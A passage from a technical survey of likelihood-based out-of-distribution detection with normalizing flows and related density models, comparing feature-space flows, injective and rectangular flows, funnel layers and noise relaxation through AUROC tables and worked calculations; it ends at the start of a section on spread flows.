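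| Training data | OOD data | Flow on features | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.932 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.818 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 0.725 | 0.919 |

The flow does better than simpler methods on images that look very different from the training data, but much worse on photographs of plants, animals and scenes.

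Before training, Cook and colleagues rescale every feature vector to length one. A vector's length mainly reflects the classifier's confidence, so an unusually clear picture of a cat can have a very long vector, and the flow may score it as anomalous. Without rescaling, the AUROC fell to 0.577 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and to 0.498 for ImageNet against iNaturalist.

Training for longer also made detection worse. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.961 after the first epoch to 0.844 after a thousand, although the likelihood of both datasets rose. Part of that rise may come from rescaling the features to length one, which places them on a sphere with one dimension fewer than the feature space. A flow can then raise the likelihood of familiar and unfamiliar features alike by concentrating its density near the sphere. This would not by itself explain the lower AUROC, which Cook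 and colleagues link partly to overfitting.

The AUROC peaked long before the likelihood of held-out normal images began to fall, so a user could not rely on the usual test for overfitting to decide when to stop training. According to Cook and colleagues, the best number of epochs depends on the OOD data, the flow and the encoder. They use one epoch throughout for consistency. They never train the detector on anomalies, but they discovered the benefit of short training by measuring how well the detector performed on them.

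### FlowCon

Aathreya and Canavan (2024), in *FlowCon*, add class labels. An ordinary flow maps all classes to one Gaussian, whereas FlowCon learns a separate Gaussian for each class. It uses a RealNVP model with eight coupling blocks, which produces a latent vector, a mean and a standard deviation for every training image. A contrastive loss rewards the model when images of the same class have high density under each other's Gaussians and penalises it when images of other classes do. The total loss is

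L = L_con + λ · L_flow

where L_con is the contrastive loss, L_flow is the usual negative log-likelihood and λ is 0.07. After training, Aathreya and Canavan average the means and standard deviations within each class. The score of a new image is the highest density that any class Gaussian gives its latent vector. This score leaves out the Jacobian determinant, so it is not the exact likelihood even of the features.

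The table shows AUROCs for two classifiers. The baseline is each classifier's highest class probability, which doesn't use a flow. "Six other sets" is an average over SVHN, textures, scenes and similar datasets.

| Training data | OOD data | FlowCon, ResNet-18 | Baseline, ResNet-18 | FlowCon, WideResNet | Baseline, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | six other sets | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.964 | 0.915 |
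| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.940 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 | six other sets | 0.882 | 0.793 | 0.836 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.828 | 0.765 | 0.670 | 0.729 |

With WideResNet, FlowCon performs worse than the baseline whenever the OOD images resemble the training data. Aathreya and Canavan attribute this to the requirement that latent and input dimensions match. WideResNet produces only 128 features, so the flow has 128 latent coordinates, which they believe is too few for it to learn well. The requirement can therefore also hurt performance by making a flow too small. But the two classifiers differ in other ways, and they did not vary the number of features within one classifier.

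FlowCon is also sensitive to λ. With WideResNet and CIFAR-100, the average AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.836 at the chosen value and between 0.756 and 0.786 at the four other values tested. Someone without examples of anomalies would have no obvious way to find the best λ.

### Newer density models and encoders

Two 2025 studies replace the coupling flow with a diffusion model, which can be converted into a continuous flow after training so that its likelihood can be computed in the same way. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, conclude that likelihood is "not inherently flawed" as an OOD score. Working with features saves computation. Ding and colleagues' model trained in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and scored 1,500 feature vectors per second.

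The training data was ImageNet, and the AUROC is averaged over four OOD datasets. The table compares the likelihood with a simple alternative, the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (trained with labels) | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO (no labels) | 0.872 | 0.873 |
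| MAE (no labels) | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| ResNet-50d (trained with labels) | 0.832 | 0.897 |

Changing the encoder shifts the AUROC by up to 0.31, while changing the score shifts it by at most 0.065. With class labels, the ViT result rises to 0.964, just above the best competitor's 0.962. However, pretraining may have exposed the encoder to some of the anomalies. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K when the OOD images came from that dataset, and Ding and colleagues' ViT was also pretrained on it.

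An encoder can also be unsuited to the task. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of healthy tissue as normal and tumours as anomalies. Likelihoods detected the tumours with an AUROC of 0.894 on features from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. *PatchFlow* (2026) describes the same limitation in factory inspection, where earlier detectors such as DifferNet and CFLOW-AD apply flows to the features of general-purpose encoders. *ResAD++* (2025) trains its flow on both normal and abnormal features, mapping the two kinds to separate Gaussians. It therefore uses information about anomalies that the basic two-stage detector does not need.

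*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports less consistent results with ResNet-18 features. The diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When the model was trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the AUROC averaged 0.522 on similar OOD images and 0.638 on very different ones. A Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.709 and 0.772, in under a minute of computation. The paper suggests that the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

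### Does a better density detect better?

Ding and colleagues trained many models on DINOv2 features, varying the models' depth, learning rate and training time. The models that assigned higher likelihoods to held-out normal data detected anomalies better. Cook and colleagues found no such relationship when they compared flows. A Residual Flow is normally a stronger density model than RealNVP, but it scored 0.803 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while RealNVP scored 0.863.

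Li and colleagues found the opposite relationship. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to ResNet-50 features, with a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then moved this matrix step by step towards the identity, which treats all directions alike. The model's fit to the normal data got worse at each step, but its AUROC improved.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers an explanation. A well-fitted Gaussian divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction, which hides anomalies that differ mainly in directions where normal data already vary a lot. Suppose normal features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An anomaly displaced by 10 in the wide direction loses only 0.5 nats of log-likelihood, while a normal image displaced by 0.2 in the narrow one loses 2. If the identity matrix replaces the fitted covariance,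 the losses are 50 and 0.02 nats. An accurate flow would weight deviations much as the well-fitted Gaussian does. The accurate model does better if anomalies differ mainly in the narrow directions, so these conflicting results need not reflect an error in any of the experiments.

### The objection to feature-based detection

Li and colleagues argue that feature-based methods test whether an image's features are unusual, rather than whether the image comes from another distribution. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may not learn the features that would distinguish other images from them. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and a Gaussian-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

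To measure such overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features and tested it on new images. Its error, one minus the AUROC, was above 5% for ImageNet against the similar ImageNet-OOD, even with the largest DINOv2 encoder. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear detector could use differences that a linear one misses. Still, the result shows that scale alone has not removed the overlap.

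Useful features can also be hard to find among irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best against a given OOD dataset, which raised the AUROC of the Gaussian-based detector by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best against ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so one cannot tell which directions to keep without knowing the anomalies in advance.

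Even an exact density of the features would not guarantee the best detection, because the best score also depends on the OOD density. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data from a Gaussian centred at 0 and anomalies from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring points by the true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, effectively ranks points by how far right they lie and reaches 0.921, the best possible value. But if the anomalies are centred at −2 instead, the wrong model drops to 0.079, while the true density stays at 0.855. Someone who knows nothing about the anomalies might therefore prefer an accurate density.

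Li and colleagues still see a role for compression. They imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds makes each dog look 100 times rarer than each cat, which is useless for detecting other animals. A detector should model a coarser description that keeps only relevant differences. Which differences are relevant depends on what the user wants to detect, and a classifier's features may not capture them.

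Balachandran replies that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One test on scanned documents used memos as the OOD class, even though both the classifier and the detector had been trained on data that included memos. The detector fits a Gaussian to changes in the network's features when parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.326, and it rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier.

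The gap that Li and colleagues describe persisted after the tests were corrected. In 19 corrected or otherwise clean tests, a linear classifier trained with OOD examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained without them matched it. The gap was especially large for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the linear classifier reached 0.882 and the other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

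## Flows with fewer latent dimensions than inputs

An injective flow can have fewer latent dimensions than inputs because it maps the latent vector onto a surface inside the input space. Its likelihood measures density only along that surface, not how far an input lies from it, so a detector also needs that distance. Injective flows trained on clothing images correctly assign lower likelihoods to handwritten digits, but using fewer latent dimensions has hardly helped distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from the house numbers in SVHN. Funnel layers also shorten the latent vector but keep an exact density over the whole input space.

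### Density on a surface

Let f be a smooth map from d latent coordinates to D input coordinates, where d is smaller than D and different latent vectors map to different inputs. Its Jacobian J has D rows and d columns. Moving latent coordinate i by a tiny amount ε moves the output by ε times column i of J, so f turns a tiny latent cube with sides ε into a slanted patch whose edges are ε times the columns of J.

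For d = 2, the patch is a parallelogram. If the columns of J have lengths a and b and meet at an angle θ, the matrix JᵀJ has a² and b² on its diagonal and ab·cos θ in the other two places. Its determinant is a²b² − a²b²cos²θ = (ab·sin θ)², which is the square of the parallelogram's area when ε = 1. In any number of dimensions, f multiplies volume by the square root of det(JᵀJ).

The cube and the patch hold the same probability, so the density on the surface is the latent density divided by this factor:

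log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ), where x = f(z)

If d equals D, det(JᵀJ) is the square of det J, and the formula becomes the usual one for flows. The volume term has a minus sign because f maps the latent vector to the input, the opposite direction to the earlier map g.

The function f(z) = (z, 2z) maps a one-dimensional latent variable onto a line in the plane. Its Jacobian is the column (1, 2), so JᵀJ = 1² + 2² = 5, and f stretches lengths by √5 ≈ 2.236. With a standard Gaussian base, the density at the origin is 0.399/2.236 = 0.178 per unit of length along the line.

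Points off the line have no density under this formula because no z produces them. Real images almost never lie exactly on a learned surface, so an injective flow needs an encoder that assigns a latent vector to every input and recovers z exactly for inputs on the surface. Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* that using the encoder in the formula amounts to projecting the input onto the surface and evaluating the density there.

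### Why a detector also needs the distance

The nearest point on the line to (1, 0) is (0.2, 0.4), which is √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.894 away. There, z = 0.2 and the density is 0.178 · exp(−0.02) = 0.175, almost the maximum. The point (200.2, −99.6) also projects to (0.2, 0.4), so it gets the same density, although it is about 224 from the line.

The result also depends on the encoder. Another valid encoder for this line reads off the first coordinate. It sends (1, 0) to z = 1, which corresponds to (1, 2) on the line, where the density is 0.108 and the distance from the input is 2. The two encoders agree at every point on the line but nowhere else. Training on normal data does little to determine how an encoder projects unfamiliar inputs, so their scores can be somewhat arbitrary even when the density on the surface is exact.

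Distance from the line alone isn't enough either. In the example, the point (10, 20) lies on the line, but z = 10 is practically impossible under a standard Gaussian. Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, using data on a semicircle. If two points are equally far from the arc, they consider the one near a densely populated stretch more normal, because they expect small deviations from common data.

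Their solution is to add the two quantities:

anomaly score = −log p(x) + λ · (distance from the surface)²

If real data scatter around a flat surface with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every perpendicular direction, the weight λ is 1/(2σ²), because the log-density in the full space is the log-density on the surface minus distance²/(2σ²), plus a constant. For the point (1, 0), the penalty is 0.4 nats with σ = 1 and 40 nats with σ = 0.1. The point (3, 6) lies on the line, so it has no distance penalty, but it loses 4.5 nats because it is at z = 3. The point (1, 0) therefore looks more normal than (3, 6) with σ = 1 and less normal with σ = 0.1.

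One could estimate σ² by dividing the average squared distance on held-out normal data by D − d. This requires no anomalies, but it assumes that images deviate from the surface equally in all directions. The sum is again a density over the full input space, so the entropy decomposition applies to it, although the decomposition does not directly apply to a density on a surface.

Another option is to flag an input if its density falls below one threshold or its distance from the surface exceeds another. This avoids choosing λ, but the user must divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests, as with the thresholds for likelihood and local intrinsic dimension. Either way, adding the distance helps only if unfamiliar inputs lie farther from the surface than normal ones.

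### Learning the surface first

Brehmer and Cranmer's manifold-learning flow (2020) combines two ordinary flows into an injective map. A small flow h transforms the d latent coordinates. The model then appends D − d zeros and passes the resulting D coordinates through a large flow. To encode an input, it runs the large flow backwards, drops the last D − d coordinates and inverts h. The large flow still processes all D coordinates, as an ordinary flow does, so this design does not avoid the computational burden of equal dimensions.

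The determinant of JᵀJ is the difficult part. Coupling layers have triangular Jacobians, but appending zeros removes columns from the product of these Jacobians, and the determinant no longer splits into one simple factor per layer. Brehmer and Cranmer avoid it by training in two phases:

1. Train the large flow to reconstruct the training data from the first d coordinates, by minimising the squared distance between each input and its projection. This determines the surface.
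2. Keep the large flow fixed and train h by maximum likelihood on the encoded data. The determinant of the large flow does not depend on h, so the training objective can leave it out.

In practice, training alternates between the two kinds of step. Caterini and colleagues object that nothing in the reconstruction phase controls how unevenly the large flow stretches the latent space. If it stretches part of a curve by a factor of 10, the latent density there has to be 10 times the density on the curve, and h must learn a sharp peak that a more even map would avoid.

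The problem appeared in an experiment with points on a circle, most of them near the top. The two-phase method recovered the circle but usually got the distribution on it wrong. As the latent coordinate changed, the large flow's output moved fastest around the top, where the data were most common, so the encoded data were crowded into a small part of the latent space. A detector can still include the determinant if training left it out, but training without it can leave the model with a poor density.

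### Including the determinant in training

Rectangular flows keep the same architecture and train both parts together. For each training input, Caterini and colleagues maximise

log p(x) − β · ‖x − projection of x‖²

where log p(x) includes the determinant term. The reconstruction penalty is essential. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis and the model's surface is the vertical axis. Every data point then projects to the origin, and the model can raise the density there without limit by contracting the latent space. The likelihood would be excellent although the surface is perpendicular to the data. One of their runs on the circle did end up with a perpendicular surface. In most image runs they trained only on reconstruction for 25 epochs, then gradually introduced the likelihood until it had full weight after epoch 50.

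The determinant term can be computed in two ways. The exact method builds the Jacobian J one column at a time. With 20 latent coordinates and 784 pixels, this takes 20 passes of automatic differentiation, whereas building J by rows would take 784. The method then computes the determinant of the 20 by 20 matrix JᵀJ. Training has to keep all 20 calculations in memory.

The second method estimates the gradient of the term, which is all that training needs. For a parameter θ, this gradient satisfies

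∂/∂θ log det(JᵀJ) = trace of (JᵀJ)⁻¹ · ∂(JᵀJ)/∂θ

The method estimates the trace with K random vectors, as continuous flows do for the divergence. It solves a system of linear equations iteratively, using conjugate gradients, to avoid inverting JᵀJ. This needs less memory when K is small, and the estimate is correct on average if the equations are solved accurately. The method does not give the density itself, so Caterini and colleagues still use the exact method to score test images.

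Training on MNIST took about 72 hours on four graphics cards with the exact method, while two-phase training took 11 hours on one card. The solver also failed to reach accurate solutions on images, even after the number of steps that should be enough in theory. This suggests that f shrank some latent directions almost to zero, which makes the determinant sensitive to small errors.

These models are also limited in the shape of the surface they can learn. They can only bend and stretch flat d-dimensional space, so they cannot form a closed circle or several separate pieces. If the ten digits in MNIST occupied ten separate pieces, the model would have to join them with bridges on which no real digit lies. A detector that judges images by their distance from the surface could then mistake an unfamiliar image near a bridge for a normal one.

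### A bound instead of the determinant

Kumar and colleagues replace the determinant with a quantity that is easier to estimate. Let s₁ to s_d be the singular values of J, the factors by which f stretches perpendicular latent directions. The exact volume term is −½ Σ log sᵢ². Because the average of several logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of their average,

log p(x) ≥ log p_Z(z) − (d/2) · log(average of sᵢ²)

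The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of J, and the average squared singular value can be estimated by multiplying J by a random vector. The bound is exact if f stretches all directions equally. With singular values of 2 and 0.5, the area stays the same and the true volume term is zero, but the bound gives −log 2.125 = −0.754 nats. The gap depends on the input, so the bound can misrank images, as a VAE's bound can. If the average is estimated from a single random vector, the result may also no longer be a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

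These relaxed injective flows use separate networks as encoder and decoder, with 32 latent coordinates for MNIST. A penalty discourages the decoder from shrinking any direction too much, to keep different latent vectors from producing the same image. The penalty works only locally, so the surface of decoded images could still cross itself. Caterini and colleagues argue that the density formula almost certainly does not hold without strict injectivity. Kumar and colleagues use the bound to train an image generator, where a failure of the formula matters less than it would in a detector.

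### Free-form injective flows and the Normalizing AutoEncoder

Free-form injective flows, which Sorrenson and colleagues introduced in 2023, also pair an unrestricted encoder with an unrestricted decoder, but use the two networks to estimate the determinant's gradient. *NAE* (Rafae and Landwehr, 2026) describes the method and a modification of it.

In one dimension, if the encoder has slope J, the gradient of log J is the gradient of J divided by J. If the decoder is the encoder's inverse, its slope G is 1/J, so one can multiply by G instead of dividing by J. With J = 2 and G = 0.5, raising J by 0.1 should raise log J by about 0.05, and the true increase is 0.049. In higher dimensions, the decoder's Jacobian replaces the matrix inverse that rectangular flows have to approximate step by step. Random vectors again provide an estimate of the trace, and one per image is often enough.

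The same calculation works with the encoder and decoder exchanged, which gives one training term that changes the encoder and another that changes the decoder. Earlier experiments had found training stable with the encoder term and often unstable with the decoder term. Rafae and Landwehr attribute the instability to conflict with the reconstruction penalty, which pushes the product J·G towards 1. The encoder term always raises J, so it conflicts with the penalty when the product is above 1, while the decoder term always lowers G and conflicts when the product is below 1. Their Normalizing AutoEncoder (NAE) checks the product for each random vector and uses whichever term moves it towards 1.

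Rafae and Landwehr measured how well NAE generates data. On CelebA portraits, NAE had an FID of 45.7 with an ordinary Gaussian latent distribution, compared with 47.3 for free-form injective flows, and it used fewer than a third as many parameters. When they fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the encoded data, free-form injective flows did better, with 37.4 against 41.2. NAE also had the best score on three of four tabular datasets.

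Neither result shows that the densities would rank unfamiliar images correctly. The density formula can use the Jacobian of either the encoder or the decoder, and the two versions agree only where the networks are inverses of each other. Training enforces this near the normal data, but an unfamiliar image could receive quite different scores from the two versions.

### Random projection flows

The volume term is trivial if the map to the latent space is linear and fixed. In *Random Projection Flows for Efficient Manifold Density Estimation*, Amin and Kazi (2025) project the data onto d random perpendicular directions and multiply by √(D/d), so that vectors keep roughly their original length. They then fit a simple density model, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the projected data.

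For the projection matrix W, WWᵀ is D/d times the identity matrix, so the volume term is (d/2)·log(D/d) for every input. (The paper has WᵀW, whose determinant is zero when d is smaller than D, but its final constant is correct.) With D = 3,072 pixel values and d = 128 latent coordinates, the term would be 203 nats. Because it is constant, a detector based on this likelihood ranks images only by the density of their projections.

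Random projections may help with detection because they approximately preserve the distances between a limited number of points. An anomaly far from all normal data will usually remain far away after projection. But the subspace they project onto is flat and chosen without using the data, so an image's distance from it is weak evidence of whether the image is normal.

Amin and Kazi report higher likelihoods than a similar model that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On one physics dataset, their model's average log-likelihood was about −14.6 nats, compared with −20.7 for the PCA model. However, the two densities describe different projections of the data, and a projection with less variation automatically has a higher density. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. Even with a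 perfect density model, the average log-likelihood is −2.11 for PCA's one-dimensional projection and −1.88 for a direction halfway between the two, so the higher value does not mean that the second model has learned more about the data.

The same problem affects Amin and Kazi's image results. They report −4,885 nats on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,367 for a single Gaussian and 3,049 for a masked autoregressive flow. The first number is a density over the shorter latent vector and the others are densities over all pixel values, so the difference cannot measure how much worse the random projection is. They acknowledge that the method has trouble with complex images.

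### Funnel layers

Funnel layers reduce the latent dimension without confining the model to a surface. Klein, Raine and colleagues (2021), in *Funnels*, split the input into a part x₋, which the layer will drop, and a part x₊, which it transforms into the latent vector z. The transformation can depend on x₋, but for any fixed x₋ it must be invertible. A second model predicts the dropped part from z. The log-likelihood is:

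log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log p(x₋ | z) + log |det ∂z/∂x₊|

This is exact because the map from (x₋, x₊) to (x₋, z) would be an ordinary coupling layer if the layer kept x₋. Its Jacobian would be square and triangular, with the same determinant as ∂z/∂x₊. The density of the pair (x₋, z) is p_Z(z) times p(x₋ | z). The model accounts for the dropped coordinates through their conditional density instead of storing them in the latent vector.

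For example, let z = x₊ − x₋, and let the second model predict that x₋ is Gaussian with mean z and standard deviation 0.5. The input x₋ = 1, x₊ = 2 gives z = 1.

1. The base term is −½ · 1² − 0.919 = −1.419.
2. The prediction for x₋ is exactly right, so its log-density is −0.919 − ln 0.5 = −0.226.
3. The determinant is 1, so the volume term is zero and the log-likelihood is −1.645 nats.

The input x₋ = −1, x₊ = 0 has the same latent vector, but x₋ is now four standard deviations from its predicted value, which lowers the log-likelihood by 8 nats, to −9.645. The conditional term thus has the same role as distance in an injective flow, with a weight that the model learns from the data.

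Dropping latent coordinates lowers the likelihood only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a spline flow, which is a type of coupling flow, reached 3.38 bits per dimension (lower is better) with all 3,072 coordinates. A funnel version of the same flow reached 3.46 with 192 coordinates, while a VAE with 192 reached 7.45.

To test anomaly detection, Klein and colleagues trained several models on MNIST digits and compared the average bits per dimension for new digits and for clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. A higher value means a lower likelihood.

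| Model | Latent coordinates | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel spline flow | 4 | 1.21 | 23.42 |
| Funnel spline flow | 16 | 1.28 | 11.32 |
| Ordinary spline flow | 768 | 1.10 | 4.80 |
| VAE | 4 | 7.30 | 10.40 |
| VAE | 16 | 6.95 | 12.66 |

The funnel models widened the gap considerably, but the ordinary flow already ranked the two datasets correctly on average, by about 2,000 nats per image. RealNVP and Glow had reached an AUROC of 1.000 on this pair in earlier tests, so that score could not improve. The table does not include the more difficult reverse test, with clothing as the training data and digits as the anomalies.

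Funnels may not solve the difficult case. Their likelihood is a density over all pixels, so low-entropy images can still get a higher likelihood from being concentrated. The conditional term also raises the likelihood of images whose dropped pixels are easy to predict, much as an ordinary coupling layer does.

### Rectangular flows on clothing and digits

Caterini and colleagues did run the difficult test. They trained rectangular flows with 20 latent coordinates and used only the log-likelihood on the surface to separate the two datasets. They report the accuracy of a decision stump, a classifier that applies a single threshold:

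| Training method | Trained on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST as OOD | Trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Exact determinant | 91% | 92% |
| Estimated, one random vector | 78% | 97% |
| Estimated, four random vectors | 89% | 77% |
| Two phases | 96% | 98% |

Accuracy alone doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because a decision stump can also learn to flag high likelihoods as out-of-distribution. RealNVP's ranking on the first pair was badly inverted, with an AUROC of 0.108, but a reversed threshold would still classify about 81% of the images correctly if the log-likelihoods of both datasets were Gaussian with equal spread. A plot of the exact method's likelihoods is stronger evidence, because it shows clothing images clearly scoring higher than digits. The inversion had disappeared, and training on MNIST instead did not create a new one.

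The two-phase method did best on both pairs, although its training ignored the determinant. This suggests that the improvement comes from the low-dimensional surface rather than from accounting for the determinant during training. All methods used the exact determinant for scoring. The two-phase model generated worse clothing images than the exact method, with an FID of 319 compared with 296, so better image generation again did not mean better detection. Each accuracy comes from one selected run, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

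Clothing images, however, had smaller reconstruction errors than digits even when the model had been trained on digits, so adding this error to the score would have made that detector worse. Caterini and colleagues suspect that the network architecture is the cause, since the same thing happened with the two-phase method. One possible reason is that squared error is large wherever a reconstruction misplaces a sharp edge, and digits consist mostly of bright strokes on black.

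They also tried CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Neither way of training performed well, though the results seemed to them somewhat better than those of ordinary flows. They suggest that more tuning or a more suitably shaped surface might help.

### Adding a distance penalty to Glow

Razavi and colleagues tested colour images more thoroughly. They consider the injective formula too computationally demanding for large images, so they train an ordinary Glow and treat its first d latent coordinates as positions on the surface. To reconstruct an image, they set the remaining coordinates to zero and run the flow backwards. Training minimises the usual negative log-likelihood plus 100 times the reconstruction loss, and this sum is also the anomaly score. Because the likelihood still covers all 3,072 pixel values, the test evaluates the combination of likelihood and reconstruction error more than the density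 on a surface.

These are the AUROCs with a squared-error loss:

| Training data | OOD data | Plain Glow | d = 500 | d = 50 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.688 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.359 | 0.930 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.122 | 0.135 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.790 | 0.745 |
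| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.662 | 0.916 | 0.935 | 0.990 |

When the surface had ten coordinates, the model trained on photographs went from ranking almost every handwritten digit wrongly to detecting most of them. Its ranking of house numbers against photographs remained badly inverted at every dimension. The two results probably differ because a few coordinates can reproduce the soft, low-contrast colours of a house number but not the hard black-and-white edges of a digit. If so, images that are both simple and easy to reconstruct would pass both parts of the test.

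The choice of loss matters as much as the latent dimension. Razavi and colleagues also tried the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small deviations but only linearly with large ones. They recommend it because it made far fewer mistakes than squared error in a test with MNIST as the training data and greyscale house numbers as the anomalies. But with CIFAR-10 as the training data and MNIST as the anomalies, its AUROC with ten coordinates was 0.008, compared with 0.930 for squared error. The Huber loss gives less weight to large deviations, which in this test were what identified the digits as anomalies.

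Adding a PNG correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.921, compared with 0.860 for plain Glow with the same correction. But the AUROC was 0.921 at all five latent dimensions tested, from 10 to 1,000, so the number of dimensions made no difference. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the same combination scored about 0.08, compared with plain Glow's 0.990.

### Dimension reduction in energy-based models

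Elflein's (2021) master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, examined whether dimension reduction explains why some other density models detect anomalies better than flows. An energy-based model maps an image to a single number and does not have to be invertible, so it can discard information that a flow must keep. Elflein expected this to improve anomaly detection.

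Elflein's thesis concludes that dimension reduction plays a minor role. The average detection score of energy-based models was 11.9% higher, 4.3% higher or 4.3% lower than that of flows, depending on how the energy-based models were trained. Training them on a classifier's features improved the detection of natural images by an average of 54%, even though the features for Fashion-MNIST had 640 coordinates, close to the images' 784. Bottlenecks inside the network, which compressed its internal values to a fifth of their size, also helped with natural images. This resembles the effect of bottlenecks in RealNVP and suggests that the kind of information a model keeps matters more than its number of coordinates.

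The comparison is only indirect evidence about injective flows. An energy-based model defines a density over all pixel values, however much its network compresses them, whereas an injective flow defines one only on a lower-dimensional surface within that space. Elflein also selected the models by their performance on held-out OOD images, including portraits for CIFAR-10, so a user without such images may see smaller improvements.

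### Choosing the number of dimensions

None of these experiments provides a method that a user could copy for choosing the latent dimension from the training data alone. For images, Caterini and colleagues mainly used 20 dimensions after also trying 10, 15 and 30, the last two in only a few runs. They tuned mostly on MNIST and judged the models by the quality of generated images, so they did not need anomalies to make this choice. For tables, they used half the number of columns, except for one dataset where they lowered the dimension from 4 to 2 because 4 had given poor results.

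Razavi and colleagues started with about 500 latent dimensions for portraits, a value taken from earlier work, then reported results for 10 to 1,000. The best number in their tests depended on the anomalies. A model trained on portraits detected CIFAR-10 photographs better with 50 dimensions than with 10, but detected digits better with 10. Choosing the best number for each type of anomaly would mean tuning the detector on the data it is supposed to find.

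For CIFAR-10, the largest improvements came at d = 10, below the estimated intrinsic dimension of 26. With so few coordinates, the model reconstructs only the coarse appearance of its training images. The surface then acts as a filter for familiar colours and shapes, and it probably does not match the true data manifold. If d is too large, the model can reconstruct unfamiliar images as well. At d = D, every reconstruction is perfect and the distance is always zero.

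The number of latent dimensions can be chosen without any anomalies by measuring the quality of the data the flow generates. Rafae and Landwehr found that, on a table of household electricity measurements, this quality improved as they added latent dimensions, peaked at an intermediate number and then declined slightly. They suggest that the peak may lie at the data's intrinsic dimension but leave this open. Even if it does, that number of dimensions might not be the best for detecting out-of-distribution data.

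A model with a fixed surface must also use a separate distance score to measure every deviation from that surface, including harmless ones such as camera noise. Noisy injective flows instead include these deviations in the probability model.

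## Adding independent noise to relax the dimension constraint

Independent Gaussian noise spreads data from a lower-dimensional surface over the whole input space, which gives them a density that a flow can learn. Researchers have added such noise to the latent vector, the output of an injective map, the training data and extra coordinates. In most of these models, the original data no longer have to fill the input space, but the invertible network is still at least as wide as the input. Adding noise has improved generated data in several tests, but there is almost no evidence on whether it improves OOD detection.

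### Why noise produces a density

In the earlier example, the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, where x₁ follows a standard Gaussian and x₂ is always 0. Making w smaller in a flow with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂/w can increase the data's likelihood without limit. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both coordinates gives the second coordinate a standard deviation of σ, and the data then have a density everywhere in the plane. In general, the density of noisy data at a point is the average of the noise densities centred on the clean data points, each evaluated at that point.

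The flow's average log-likelihood on the noisy data is

−log 2π − ½(1 + σ²) − ln w − σ²/(2w²)

which is highest at w = σ. With σ = 0.01, the values in nats are:

| Flow | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct along the line | −0.040 | 1.767 | −45.430 |
| Centred at x₁ = 3 | −4.540 | −2.733 | −49.930 |

The wrong flow can no longer reach a higher value than the correct one by narrowing its band. Its best value is −2.733, which the correct flow exceeds even at a poorly chosen width of 0.1.

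The noise has to include the directions in which the data do not vary. Noise in x₁ alone would leave every point on the axis, and the likelihood would still have no maximum. With noise in all directions, the flow learns a blurred version of the data distribution. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this blur.

### Spread flows

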